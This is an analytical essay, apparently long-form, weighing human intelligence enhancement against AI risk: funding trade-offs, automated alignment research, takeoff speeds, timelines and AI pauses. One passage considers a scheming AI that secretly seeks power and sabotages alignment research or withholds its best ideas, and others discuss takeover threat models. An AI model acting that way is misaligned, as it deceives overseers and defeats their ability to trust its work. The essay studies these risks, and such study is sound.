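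Enhancement might also give governments a clearer goal than "wait until AI is safe". MIRI notes that regulators may struggle to tell when AI development can safely resume. Soares suggested that researchers could pursue brain emulation or enhancement instead, where success would be easier to recognise and the risks far lower. Regulators could test whether someone had become better at solving hard problems, though they would still have to judge that person's plan for AI.

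The obvious objection is that a pause of several decades may be impossible to achieve. MIRI considers its policy work very unlikely to succeed, and pursues it because every other plan it knows of seems even less likely to work. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan fails without a long halt. Benson-Tilsen's case depends less on one because, as he told a commenter, he is counting both on a pause and on AI taking longer than expected.

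He also hopes that a believable programme of enhancement would make a pause easier to get. People often justify AGI by saying that humanity lacks the brainpower to cure cancer or slow ageing. If smarter people could do those things, there would be less reason to take the risk. A commenter on *New cause area* disagreed, arguing that companies build AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper and more controllable than any group of geniuses and to arrive much sooner. The commenter is probably right about the companies. Voters and governments might be easier to persuade, but it is hard to win support for a cure that depends on children growing up when AI companies promise one within a few years.

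### Would the money do more elsewhere?

People who expect AI soon can reasonably argue that donors should fund AI safety directly instead. Riccardo Zucco, another commenter on *New cause area*, argued that the case for enhancement is much weaker if AI arrives soon, and the calculation supports him. At a hazard rate of 20 per cent, bringing a distant rescue forward by ten years achieves almost nothing.

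Benson-Tilsen mostly accepts this, but replies that money for alignment research also achieves very little. He spent about a decade on the problem, much of it at MIRI, and concluded that it was extremely difficult and nowhere near on track. He thinks the next dollar would do much more if it went toward enhancement or a global ban on AGI research, and admits that this is controversial.

For someone who considers the three hazard rates equally likely, bringing enhancement forward by ten years lowers the chance of AI causing ruin by about 0.2 percentage points after scaling down, or about 0.02 points per year. With a 50 per cent chance of ruin, direct safety work would be the better use of the money if it could reduce that chance below 49.98 per cent for the cost of speeding up enhancement by a year. Nobody can measure such a small change or knows what speeding up enhancement by a year would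 cost. The decision depends on how hopeless alignment research looks, and most people in the field are less pessimistic than Benson-Tilsen.

Even so, a donor who shares their view might want to put a little money into enhancement. Zucco himself calls it a "secondary strategy" that could deserve some funding for the sake of diversification. Someone who gives 95 per cent of their money to AI safety and 5 per cent to enhancement loses little if AI arrives in 2029, and will have helped start something useful if it arrives in 2060.

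Enhancement is also an indirect way to reduce the danger from AI. Researchers have to find a method that works, enough people have to use it, some of those people have to choose to work on the danger, and they have to succeed. If each step has a two-thirds chance, given the ones before it, all four happen about 20 per cent of the time, which is the figure used above. It would be easy to argue for a lower one. The commenter who doubted Benson-Tilsen's account of why companies build AGI also asked what share of the world's smartest people work on this problem now. The share is tiny, and parents who pay to have exceptionally clever children may want them to pursue other careers.

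Benson-Tilsen's answer is to make the technology cheap and widely available, so that some of the many people who benefit also have the wisdom and persistence for the job. They might not need to solve alignment. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that smarter people could write better treaties, policies and professional rules, or speed up science and medicine enough to weaken the case for rushing to superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen isn't sure whether enhanced people would be more likely to solve alignment or find some other way to make the world safe. These possibilities make the route more likely to succeed, but they are too vague to raise the 20 per cent by much.

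### Could AI do the research sooner?

Many alignment researchers expect AI systems to do the work that Yudkowsky and Soares want to leave to enhanced people. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* carefully compares the two approaches. It focuses on what he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

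He argues that building such an AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could also do the research. So if unenhanced people could solve the whole problem, they could also build the AI researcher and let it do the rest much faster. They might be able to build it even if they couldn't solve the whole problem alone.

AIs could do alignment research much faster than people. Suppose alignment needs 10,000 person-years of work by top experts. The 1,100 people in the field in 2025 would take about nine years, even if all of them were that good. A hundred thousand copies of an AI, each working ten times as fast as a person, would take less than four days. In practice, they would have to wait for experiments and computing power, but they could still finish long before a child conceived today learns to read.

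Carlsmith supports careful work on enhanced human labour, but thinks most forms of it would take a long time to develop and would still leave people thinking at biological speed and unable to copy themselves. This applies to brain-computer interfaces as much as to genetic enhancement. Brain emulation is the only form he knows of that avoids the limits on speed and copying, but he considers it unwise to count on either emulation or a long pause in AI development.

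He recommends enhancement mainly for a world in which even unlimited research at the level of today's best experts would fail. But anyone who believes this has to explain why enhanced people would succeed. The usual explanation is that some ideas are beyond ordinary experts, however many there are, much as a thousand competent physicists might not have matched one Einstein. If so, a few people of extraordinary ability could achieve more than a million copies of an AI that merely equals the experts. An AI could also surpass the experts, but then people would have to decide whether to trust it.

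Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan to automate alignment research would fail, because an AI smart enough to solve a problem that has defeated the best human researchers would be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody would know how to check its answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a similar worry without assuming that the AI is hostile. It argues that alignment involves many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Even AIs doing the research honestly could therefore produce a convincing safety assessment that was catastrophically wrong, and a company could release a misaligned AI because of it.

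Carlsmith takes the problem of checking seriously, but thinks its difficulty depends on the kind of research. People have a good record of telling good work from bad when experiments or formal proofs can test a result. Their record is much worse in philosophy and forecasting, where they mostly have to judge arguments by thinking them through, and parts of alignment resemble those subjects. He would automate the testable research first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could train an AI on easy problems, study how it behaves on harder ones that people can still check, and use the results to estimate how far to trust it on problems that people can't check.

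A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so people can safely use some work they couldn't have produced or even read. Most arguments about alignment have no such proof, and AI may be a poor judge of them. In Epoch AI's test of ordinary research tasks, models preferred their own output to better human work. Such models could easily convince each other of a bad theory of alignment, as alchemists did with chemistry.

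Scheming would make all this harder. An AI that secretly wanted power might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas, and Carlsmith thinks people relying on such an AI should first look for another plan. Enhanced people would have an advantage in that situation, because others would have better reasons to believe they were trying to help. But their work would still need checking. If people with an IQ of 200 announced that they had solved alignment, the governments that had to approve their design couldn't follow it either, and would have to trust that the researchers were honest and had made no mistakes.

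AI research labour is also likely to be available decades before enhanced geniuses are, so it deserves much more of the money. Enhancement covers the case in which nobody can make the AI's research trustworthy and governments halt AI development before it's too late. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* proposes combining the two by using AI to help develop enhanced human labour. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider AI that works only on biotechnology, but they would still want the halt, because even people far smarter than Einstein would need years to use what the AI had given them.

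## Could smarter people make the danger from AI greater?

Smarter people could make the danger greater, because some of them would probably help build more powerful AI. Whether they would do more harm than good depends largely on whether AI safety or AI development gains more from exceptional ability. Benson-Tilsen campaigns for enhancement but has written an essay on each side. *HIA and X-risk part 1* gives his reasons for thinking enhancement would lower the risk of human extinction. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason he could think of why enhancement might raise that risk. He doesn't believe all the arguments in the second essay, but says some give him "real pause".

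Part 2 assumes that AGI will kill everyone unless someone solves alignment first, so it counts any progress towards AGI as harmful. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well would be less worried about enhanced people speeding up its development.

### Is today's level of intelligence the safest?

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk from AI, because making them less intelligent wouldn't, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest one.

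He takes this from *The Reversal Test* (2006), which Bostrom and Ord wrote to expose status quo bias, the mistake of preferring something because it is already in place. In one experiment they describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although chance should have given roughly half of them the gift they liked less.

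Bostrom and Ord's test is for people who think that raising some quantity would be bad. If they also think that lowering it would be bad, they have to explain why the present level is better than a higher or lower one. Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be a good explanation. Evolution has probably produced hearts that are a good size for the body, and the United States might reasonably decide that switching to metric units isn't worth the trouble.

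To deal with the disruption that change can cause, they imagine a poison in the water supply that makes everyone less intelligent, and a safe gene therapy that exactly makes up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become smarter than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this.

The reversal test works less well for AI risk. Most people would rather be smarter, but that doesn't mean being smarter would make them safer from AI. Less intelligent people might have taken decades longer to invent modern AI, so someone who sees AGI as the main danger could deny that lowering intelligence would be bad in this respect. But it would also slow alignment research, so the answer isn't obvious. Bostrom and Ord also say the test is less decisive for very large changes, which are the ones Benson-Tilsen wants. *The reversal test, status quo bias,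 and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke 2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought.

Part 2 gives the kind of explanation the test requires. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now, and they could fail to control dangerous technology if intelligence suddenly increased.

### Does doing good take more insight than doing harm?

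Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He thinks it is likewise much easier to build an AI that wreaks havoc than one that benefits people. Developers can keep trying to build AGI and learn from each failure, but they may get only one attempt at making it safe. Extra brainpower should therefore help safety more than it helps efforts to build AGI.

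The philosophers Persson and Savulescu argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that cognitive enhancement creates acute problems because it is easier to harm than to benefit. As science advances, smaller groups become able to cause a catastrophe, and any large population will contain a few people who want to. Suppose 10,000 people are able to cause one and one person in 100,000 wants to. The chance that at least one of the 10,000 wants to is about 10 per cent. If enhancement raises the number who are able to 100,000, the chance rises to 63 per cent.

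Persson and Savulescu conclude that people need biological help to become more moral as well. The philosopher John Harris replies in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. That is plausible when people do harm because they don't foresee the consequences, but less so when they foresee them and don't care. A brilliant person who wrongly thought their AGI design was safe could also cause a catastrophe without wanting one.

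Whether smarter people would make AI more dangerous depends on what is holding AGI back. If companies can already build it with the people and computers they have, smarter people would add little to the danger and might add a lot to safety. If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, smarter people might supply them.

This complicates the argument that enhancement is a hedge against dangerous AI. Enhanced people will probably be ready in time only if AGI takes decades. Apart from a pause, the most likely reason for such a delay is that AGI needs difficult new ideas. So in many of the futures where enhancement should help, enhanced people could also find those ideas sooner and shorten the delay.

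### Which AI research would speed up?

Part 2 places research on AI's capabilities on a spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". Red research takes ideas that already work and applies them on a huge scale, with large training runs and plenty of publicity. Blue research looks for new theoretical ideas, often in small groups with ordinary computers. Benson-Tilsen thinks that Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, but that Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

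He expects enhancement to speed up Blue research more, because it depends most on having difficult ideas, while Red research also needs chips, electricity and money. Very intelligent people may also be drawn to ambitious technical puzzles they can work on alone. This would be a serious problem during a pause, since inspectors can find a data centre by its power use and heat but can't easily find someone thinking about algorithms at home.

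Red research could still gain indirectly. It has the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people, and its leaders might hurry to finish before such people replaced them or stopped their work. A government might also rush to build AGI if a rival country had enhancement and wouldn't share it. Fear of enhancement could therefore do harm before enhancement had made anybody smarter. Companies that expect AGI within a few years are unlikely to be affected by this fear if the enhanced people are still young children, but a method that worked on adults would be more alarming.

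Smarter people may help much less with regulation. People already know how to explain the danger, but explaining it to millions of voters takes a lot of work, and politicians need time to understand it and negotiate. Many of the people who would have to do this work are already alive, so genetic methods can't make them smarter.

Suppose that AGI needs 20 more years of research and a treaty to stop it needs 15 years of work. Hard thinking makes up 80 per cent of the research but only 20 per cent of the work on the treaty. Without enhancement, the treaty arrives five years before AGI. If smarter people do the thinking twice as fast, the research takes 4 + 8 = 12 years and the treaty takes 12 + 1.5 = 13.5 years, so the treaty arrives a year and a half too late. The percentages are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real ones.

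On the other side, Benson-Tilsen thinks smarter AI researchers would be more likely to see that their work could kill them. If people who were obviously more capable agreed that AGI was too dangerous to build, developers would also find it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorance. But recognising a danger doesn't always stop people from contributing to it, as with Musk, who puts the chance of annihilation at 10 to 20 per cent and still owns an AI company.

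Benson-Tilsen's hope that cures from human scientists would weaken the motive for building AGI is part of a wider argument about abundance. He thinks a richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties, and he points to centuries in which people have become richer, healthier and less warlike. But rich societies can also afford enormous data centres, and the same centuries produced nuclear weapons, so greater wealth could either weaken or strengthen the motive for building AGI.

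### Would alignment research gain as much?

Even if enhancement sped up alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment might still come too late. If AGI is 10 years away and solving alignment would take 20, doubling the speed of both brings AGI in 5 years and alignment in 10. In this example, alignment has to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities to come first.

Part 2 gives several reasons why alignment research might speed up less than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can run many experiments in parallel, see quickly which ones work and combine the results. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important alignment problems mostly appear only in actual AGIs, and that researchers have to understand many earlier failures before they know where to look. Alignment may also depend more on patience, humility and the ability to find flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ tests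 measure poorly.

He suggests that capabilities research benefits from having more fairly clever people, whereas alignment benefits mainly from more extremely clever ones. If so, raising average IQ would help alignment more, because it would increase the number of extremely clever people by a larger factor. Raising the average IQ of a million children from 100 to 115, without changing the spread, would increase the number above 130 from about 23,000 to 159,000, or sevenfold. The number above 160 would rise from about 32 to 1,350, or more than fortyfold. But extremely clever people are also the most likely to make breakthroughs in Blue research.

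Much would depend on where the smarter people chose to work. A commenter on part 2 estimated that about 7.5 million people have an IQ above 145 (revised down from 11 million) and pointed out that almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Even if all of the roughly 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in 2025 scored that high, they would be about one in 7,000 of that group. The commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, by which they meant seeing which problems matter most and acting on them. In reply, someone called the effect of enhancement on this competence "probably my most salient crux".

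Many clever people may have considered the danger and disagreed about it, or may like their other jobs, so the low share doesn't prove that they lack judgement. Still, enhanced people would face the same choices and salaries. Researchers could measure part of this now by tracking top mathematics and computing students and counting how many go into AI development and how many into safety. If ten went into development for every one in safety, that would be a good reason to fix the incentives before increasing the number of clever people.

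Benson-Tilsen replies that whatever draws so many smart people into AI development is a central source of the danger, and that fixing it may take more brainpower. That may be true, but the first enhanced people would have to choose their careers before they could fix the problem.

### Could anyone trust a greatly enhanced person?

Anyone who fears machines far smarter than people also has some reason to fear a person far smarter than everyone else. Defenders of enhancement can reply that people already share motives, and that a modest change to the brain will probably leave those motives intact.

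This reply is convincing for a gain of ten IQ points but much less so for a gain of 100. Benson-Tilsen points out that other people would find it harder to tell when a greatly enhanced person was mistaken or lying. Greatly enhanced people might become overconfident because they were used to being the smartest person in the room. People who volunteered for enhancement early, or chose it for their children, might also be unusually willing to ignore warnings. If the first enhanced people formed a close community, they could share the same blind spots and persuade everyone else to let them build AGI.

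A method of making people smarter would also tend to improve whatever its developers could measure, and IQ is much easier to measure than wisdom. Benson-Tilsen compares raising IQ without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

Enhancement might also change people's values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that antidepressants alter emotional processing and that a small variation in a single gene measurably affects how people think. Making someone substantially smarter would be a far larger intervention. The memo expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. It adds that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain.

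Bostrom and Ord compare a radically enhanced adult to a growing child, who may become a very different person without anyone thinking it a misfortune. But parents know roughly what adults are like, and nobody knows what an adult with an IQ of 200 would become.

The risk to people's values depends on the method of enhancement. Embryo selection only chooses among children the parents could have had anyway, so the children's values should mostly fall within the usual range. Drugs, implants and gene editing in adults could change someone who already has a settled character. Researchers could give these people personality tests before and after treatment, and ask their friends and families about any changes. They couldn't learn from such tests how someone would behave with a real chance to take power, so they would still have to rely on judgement for that.

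The danger also depends on who gets access to enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people, but Benson-Tilsen thinks such restrictions are largely infeasible and morally fraught. He assumes that anyone can have it, partly because this is a stricter test of whether it is safe. Wide access would also strengthen the majority who don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, whereas a small group with sole access could use it to escape control. But access would probably be unequal at first because new medical technology is usually expensive, and the first users could gain a long lead before prices fell.

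### Could brain research help to build AI?

Enhancement research might also speed up AI through what scientists learn about the brain, even if nobody becomes smarter. Bostrom raised this worry about whole brain emulation in a 2014 article for The Conversation. He expected emulation research to contribute to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying a particular brain. He thought this would probably happen before researchers could produce even a crude, distorted emulation of a person.

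Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI undesirable because its builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. According to Eth, who compared three routes to AGI in 2017, Bostrom ranked it the least safe of the three. A half-finished emulation project could therefore be worse than none, since AI developers could use its findings about the brain but nobody would have a trustworthy digital person.

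*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, explains that people who succeeded in creating brain emulations might still face a dangerous transition to artificial superintelligence later. Suppose that going straight to AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. If emulation has a 20 per cent chance and the later move to AI has a 30 per cent chance, the combined risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 per cent, which is only slightly lower.

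Implants are less of a worry because a decoder like T15's can turn signals into words without revealing how the brain learns or reasons. So far the help has mostly gone from AI to implants, whose makers use neural networks and language software that AI researchers developed. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman expect AI to drive much of the further progress in brain mapping too.

But some investors are now betting on the spillover Bostrom described. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build brain-inspired AI that uses much less power than large language models. The company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information. i-SCOOP's *Flourish AI* notes that one of the company's founders, Thomas Reardon, earlier co-founded CTRL-Labs, which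 made a wristband that turns nerve signals into computer commands, so expertise can evidently move from neural interfaces to AI. The investment shows that people expect brain research to be useful for AI, though they could be wrong.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AI forward by only about a day. The same money would bring emulation forward by about nine days once AGI existed. These are very rough averages. Most projects might contribute nothing to AI while one discovered something important about how the brain learns.

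Some brain research could help alignment more than capabilities. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues this about connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. On his theory, the cortex and several other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, including those behind people's social instincts. A map of the cortex mostly records what a brain has learned, so it gives only indirect clues about how the learning works. A map of the hypothalamus could help researchers find out where drives such as compassion come from.

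Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, make a similar case for mapping the deep-brain circuits involved in reward, self-control and sociality. They hope the maps would help developers design better reward functions, the rules that determine which behaviour an AI's training reinforces. The maps would be most useful if future AI learned in a brain-like way, and might do little for other systems.

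Byrnes is much less hopeful about completing an emulation before AGI, because he thinks anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build brain-like AI first. His argument is therefore a better case for making particular maps than for pursuing emulation. Researchers could partly check for spillover by tracing which AI methods came from neuroscience and where neuroscientists go to work. But they couldn't tell from past borrowing how useful the next discovery about the brain would be, so funders would still have to judge each project by what it was likely to uncover.

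## How do views on timelines and takeoff decide which path people back?

Two people who both expect AGI in 2030 can reasonably disagree about whether enhancement is hopeless, because they may expect takeoffs of different lengths. If AGI becomes superintelligence within months, people will have only the enhancement that exists in 2030. If the transition takes ten years, AI as good as a human scientist could work on neuroscience for much of that decade while people still decide what to do with the results.

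### How much time would AI save?

AI could design electrodes, analyse recordings and suggest experiments much faster than people do. But patients still need time to heal after surgery, and a trial that follows them for two years takes two years. If a project needs N years at the ordinary pace, and AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, the project takes

N × (1 − s + s/k) years

Suppose an implant that improves thinking needs 15 more years of work, and AI can do 60 per cent of that work ten times as fast. Those 9 years shrink to 0.9, but trials and healing still take the other 6, for a total of 6.9 years. Even infinitely fast AI would only reduce the total to 6 years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach people around the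 world.

If AGI arrives later, people can do more of the work at the ordinary pace first. The table assumes that the 60 per cent share applies to whatever work is left, and that AGI speeds it up at once.

| AGI arrives in | Ordinary work left | Time needed with AI | One-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 15 years | 6.9 years | 5.9 years late | 3.1 years early |
| 5 years | 10 years | 4.6 years | 3.6 years late | 5.4 years early |
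| 10 years | 5 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years late | 7.7 years early |
| 13 years | 2 years | 0.9 years | Just in time | 9.1 years early |

On these numbers, the length of the takeoff matters more than the date of AGI. With a ten-year takeoff, the implant is always ready before superintelligence. With a one-year takeoff, it is ready only if superintelligence arrives around the end of 2040 or later, which has about a 20 per cent chance on the timelines given earlier.

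The 15 years may be far too optimistic, since nobody has shown that an implant can improve reasoning. Trials also tend to come at the end of a project, so AI might shorten the last five years very little. But with a ten-year takeoff, even one that began tomorrow, AI would only have to do its share of the work 2.25 times as fast for the implant to be ready in time.

If a brain implant is ready three years before superintelligence and takes a year or two to master, its users get a year or two of improved work. They may get less if AI is already making most of the important decisions by then. Genetic methods benefit even less from a slow takeoff, because a child conceived at the start of a ten-year takeoff would be only about nine when it ended.

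### The case for a fast takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. A takeoff can therefore be fast because the effort is enormous or because the improvements are easy.

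The AI Futures Project expects enormous research effort, because AI that can do AI research would start something like Good's loop. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much each round of research improves the software. Suppose that software quality doubles b times whenever total research effort doubles, and that AI does research at a rate proportional to its quality. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/b − 1) times as long as the one before, so the loop speeds up if b is greater than 1.

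If b is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes about four months, and five doublings take 17 months. If b is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and five take more than 15 years. Estimates for narrow kinds of software, such as image recognition, mostly put b above 1. They cover only a few years of progress, though, and general AI research could easily have different returns.

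The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a speedup of about 1.7x. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about a year after coding is fully automated. At the slower pace Lifland and Kokotajlo measured for 2025, it would take about a year and a half.

Steven Byrnes, the researcher who favours mapping the hypothalamus, expects a fast takeoff because he thinks the improvements will be easy. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that large language models, the AI behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, that needs very little computing power. His evidence is that the brain's design is simple enough to fit in a fairly small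 genome, and that people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets without a new kind of brain for each.

Byrnes thinks such an algorithm will look useless for a long time. Once it can do something impressive, he guesses that turning it into superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* implies millions. The elapsed time would be at most two years, and possibly less than a week. He challenges people who expect a gradual takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI do impressive work but keep it well short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one.

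One objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes replied that valuable discoveries can stay hidden for a long time, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. The proof has since turned up suddenly, but an LLM found much of it, which is awkward for Byrnes because he had expected LLMs to remain ordinary research tools, like a good code library. If LLMs can make discoveries of that kind, they might also find his new algorithm, and sooner than people would.

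Byrnes combines a fairly long timeline for AGI ("probably 5–25 years") with a very short takeoff. On his view, there would be almost no period in which AGI speeds up brain research while people remain in charge, so enhancement would have to be finished before AGI arrives.

### The case for a slow takeoff

A shortage of computers for experiments could slow the self-improvement loop, because AI can't multiply chips as fast as it can copy itself. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, and compute stays fixed, each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/b − 1/2) times as long as the last. If b is 2, every doubling takes the same time, and five take two and a half years instead of 17 months. If b is 1.5, progress slows down. These figures probably exaggerate the limit, because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs.

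Hardware can improve too, but more slowly. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops: better software, better chip designs, and more chip factories. AI will probably automate the faster loops first, so an early takeoff would depend mainly on software, while a later one might have to wait for more chip factories.

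The note gives a more general reason to expect late takeoffs to be slow. If each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, both reaching AGI and getting from there to superintelligence will take longer. Long timelines should therefore usually go with slow takeoffs, and Byrnes's new algorithm is the main exception.

Slow-moving institutions might keep people in charge for longer, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument suggests. But hospitals and the regulators who would have to approve brain implants would be slow too.

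Paul Christiano was for years the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and the world economy still grows by only about 3 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The gradual view has lost some of its credibility as a result, although he is one person responding to the same METR report as everyone else.

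A takeoff of one to three years now seems more likely than a ten-year takeoff. With a two-year takeoff, an implant could be ready in time only if it had no more than about four years of ordinary work left when AGI arrived.

### What each combination of views favours

What people want to do about enhancement also depends on how hard they think alignment is. In the grid below, a short timeline means AGI within about five years. The last column names people whose published views come closest to each combination, though few of them would accept every part of it.

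| Timeline | Takeoff | Alignment | What this favours | Closest holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Fast | Easier | Build AI carefully and leave enhancement until afterwards | Amodei |
| Short | Fast | Hard | Halt or slow AI at once; enhancement can matter only if this works | Lifland, Kokotajlo |
| Short | Slow | Easier | Use AI to develop implants as it improves | Altman |
| Short | Slow | Hard | Put early AI to work on alignment and perhaps enhancement | Carlsmith |
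| Long | Fast | Easier | Enhancement for its own benefits | Nobody prominent |
| Long | Fast | Hard | Finish alignment theory, and any enhancement, before AGI | Byrnes |
| Long | Slow | Easier | Better tools first, with enhancement as ordinary medicine | Licklider, in 1960 |
| Long | Slow | Hard | Strong augmentation, including genetic methods | Benson-Tilsen |

Enhancement looks most clearly irrelevant in the first row. Musk roughly belongs there too, since he expects superintelligence very soon and thinks it will probably go well. The second row differs only in how hard alignment is, and there enhancement becomes relevant again if governments can halt progress toward superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion without relying on any particular timeline.

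Benson-Tilsen's argument also holds if long timelines are unlikely, as long as they are likely enough to justify some preparation. Much of his disagreement with people in the first two rows is therefore about how much effort to put into preparing for an unlikely future.

People who think AGI may be near often argue that futures where it arrives soon deserve the most effort, even if they are improbable, because the danger is greater and fewer people will have prepared. A Forethought note argues that this is not obviously right. It compares how much good the same effort would do if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

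Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two researchers at Forethought each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, allowing for coups, wars and other disasters. One rated the 2035 future 29 per cent more valuable than the 2027 one, and the other rated it 54 per cent more valuable, mainly because a rushed takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

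The note concludes that experienced people who can start work immediately may well clear that bar, so they should probably concentrate on short timelines. It advises donors to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars within a year. The note doesn't discuss enhancement, but its advice to donors fits research on methods for enhancing adults quite well, since those might be ready in the late 2030s with some help from AI.

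Genetic methods would pay off mainly in futures like the 2045 one, which the two researchers rated 52 and 63 per cent as valuable as the 2035 one, mostly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. These numbers are guesses, and the researchers say they could easily have ranked the futures differently on another day. If the numbers are roughly right, a donor should discount genetic enhancement by roughly half, on top of the low chance that it arrives in time. But donors who wait can't make up the lost time by spending more later, because the children would still take just as long to grow up.

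### Could people make the window longer?

A longer wait for superintelligence would give enhancement more time, but people would keep dying of disease and old age in the meantime. Bostrom's 2026 paper weighs these deaths against the risk from AI. It considers only people alive now, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now then gives people more expected years of life than never launching it if the chance x that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, the range where (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

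Waiting can be better still if safety research reduces the risk. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ is the current death rate of 2.5 per cent a year and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years. If it halves each year, four years are enough. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait is zero, because more people would die waiting than the extra safety would save.

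The same model can be used to test a plan to wait for enhanced researchers. Suppose they need 20 years, by which time about 39 per cent of the people alive today would have died. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the wait is worthwhile only if they reduce it to below about 19 per cent. Even if they removed the risk entirely, a 40-year wait would be worthwhile only if the risk had started above about 61 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher than that, so their plan passes this test on their assumptions.

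The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them could justify a much longer wait. An effective treatment for ageing would also make a delay less harmful, since more people alive today would survive it.

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly to AGI and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers learn most about safety once they can study the actual system. That schedule would give enhancement less time before AGI and only a short pause afterwards.

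He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Algorithms and chips could keep improving while large training runs stopped, so AI might leap ahead when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He sees fewer of these dangers when the leading company slows down on its own, but its lead over competitors is only a few months.

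Anthropic has now tried a small delay of this kind. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff towards projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

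*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there wondered whether the pause simply fell between two training runs. Others pointed out that moving so many researchers is costly and that someone would probably expose a fake pause.

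Delaying Anthropic's training run will do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

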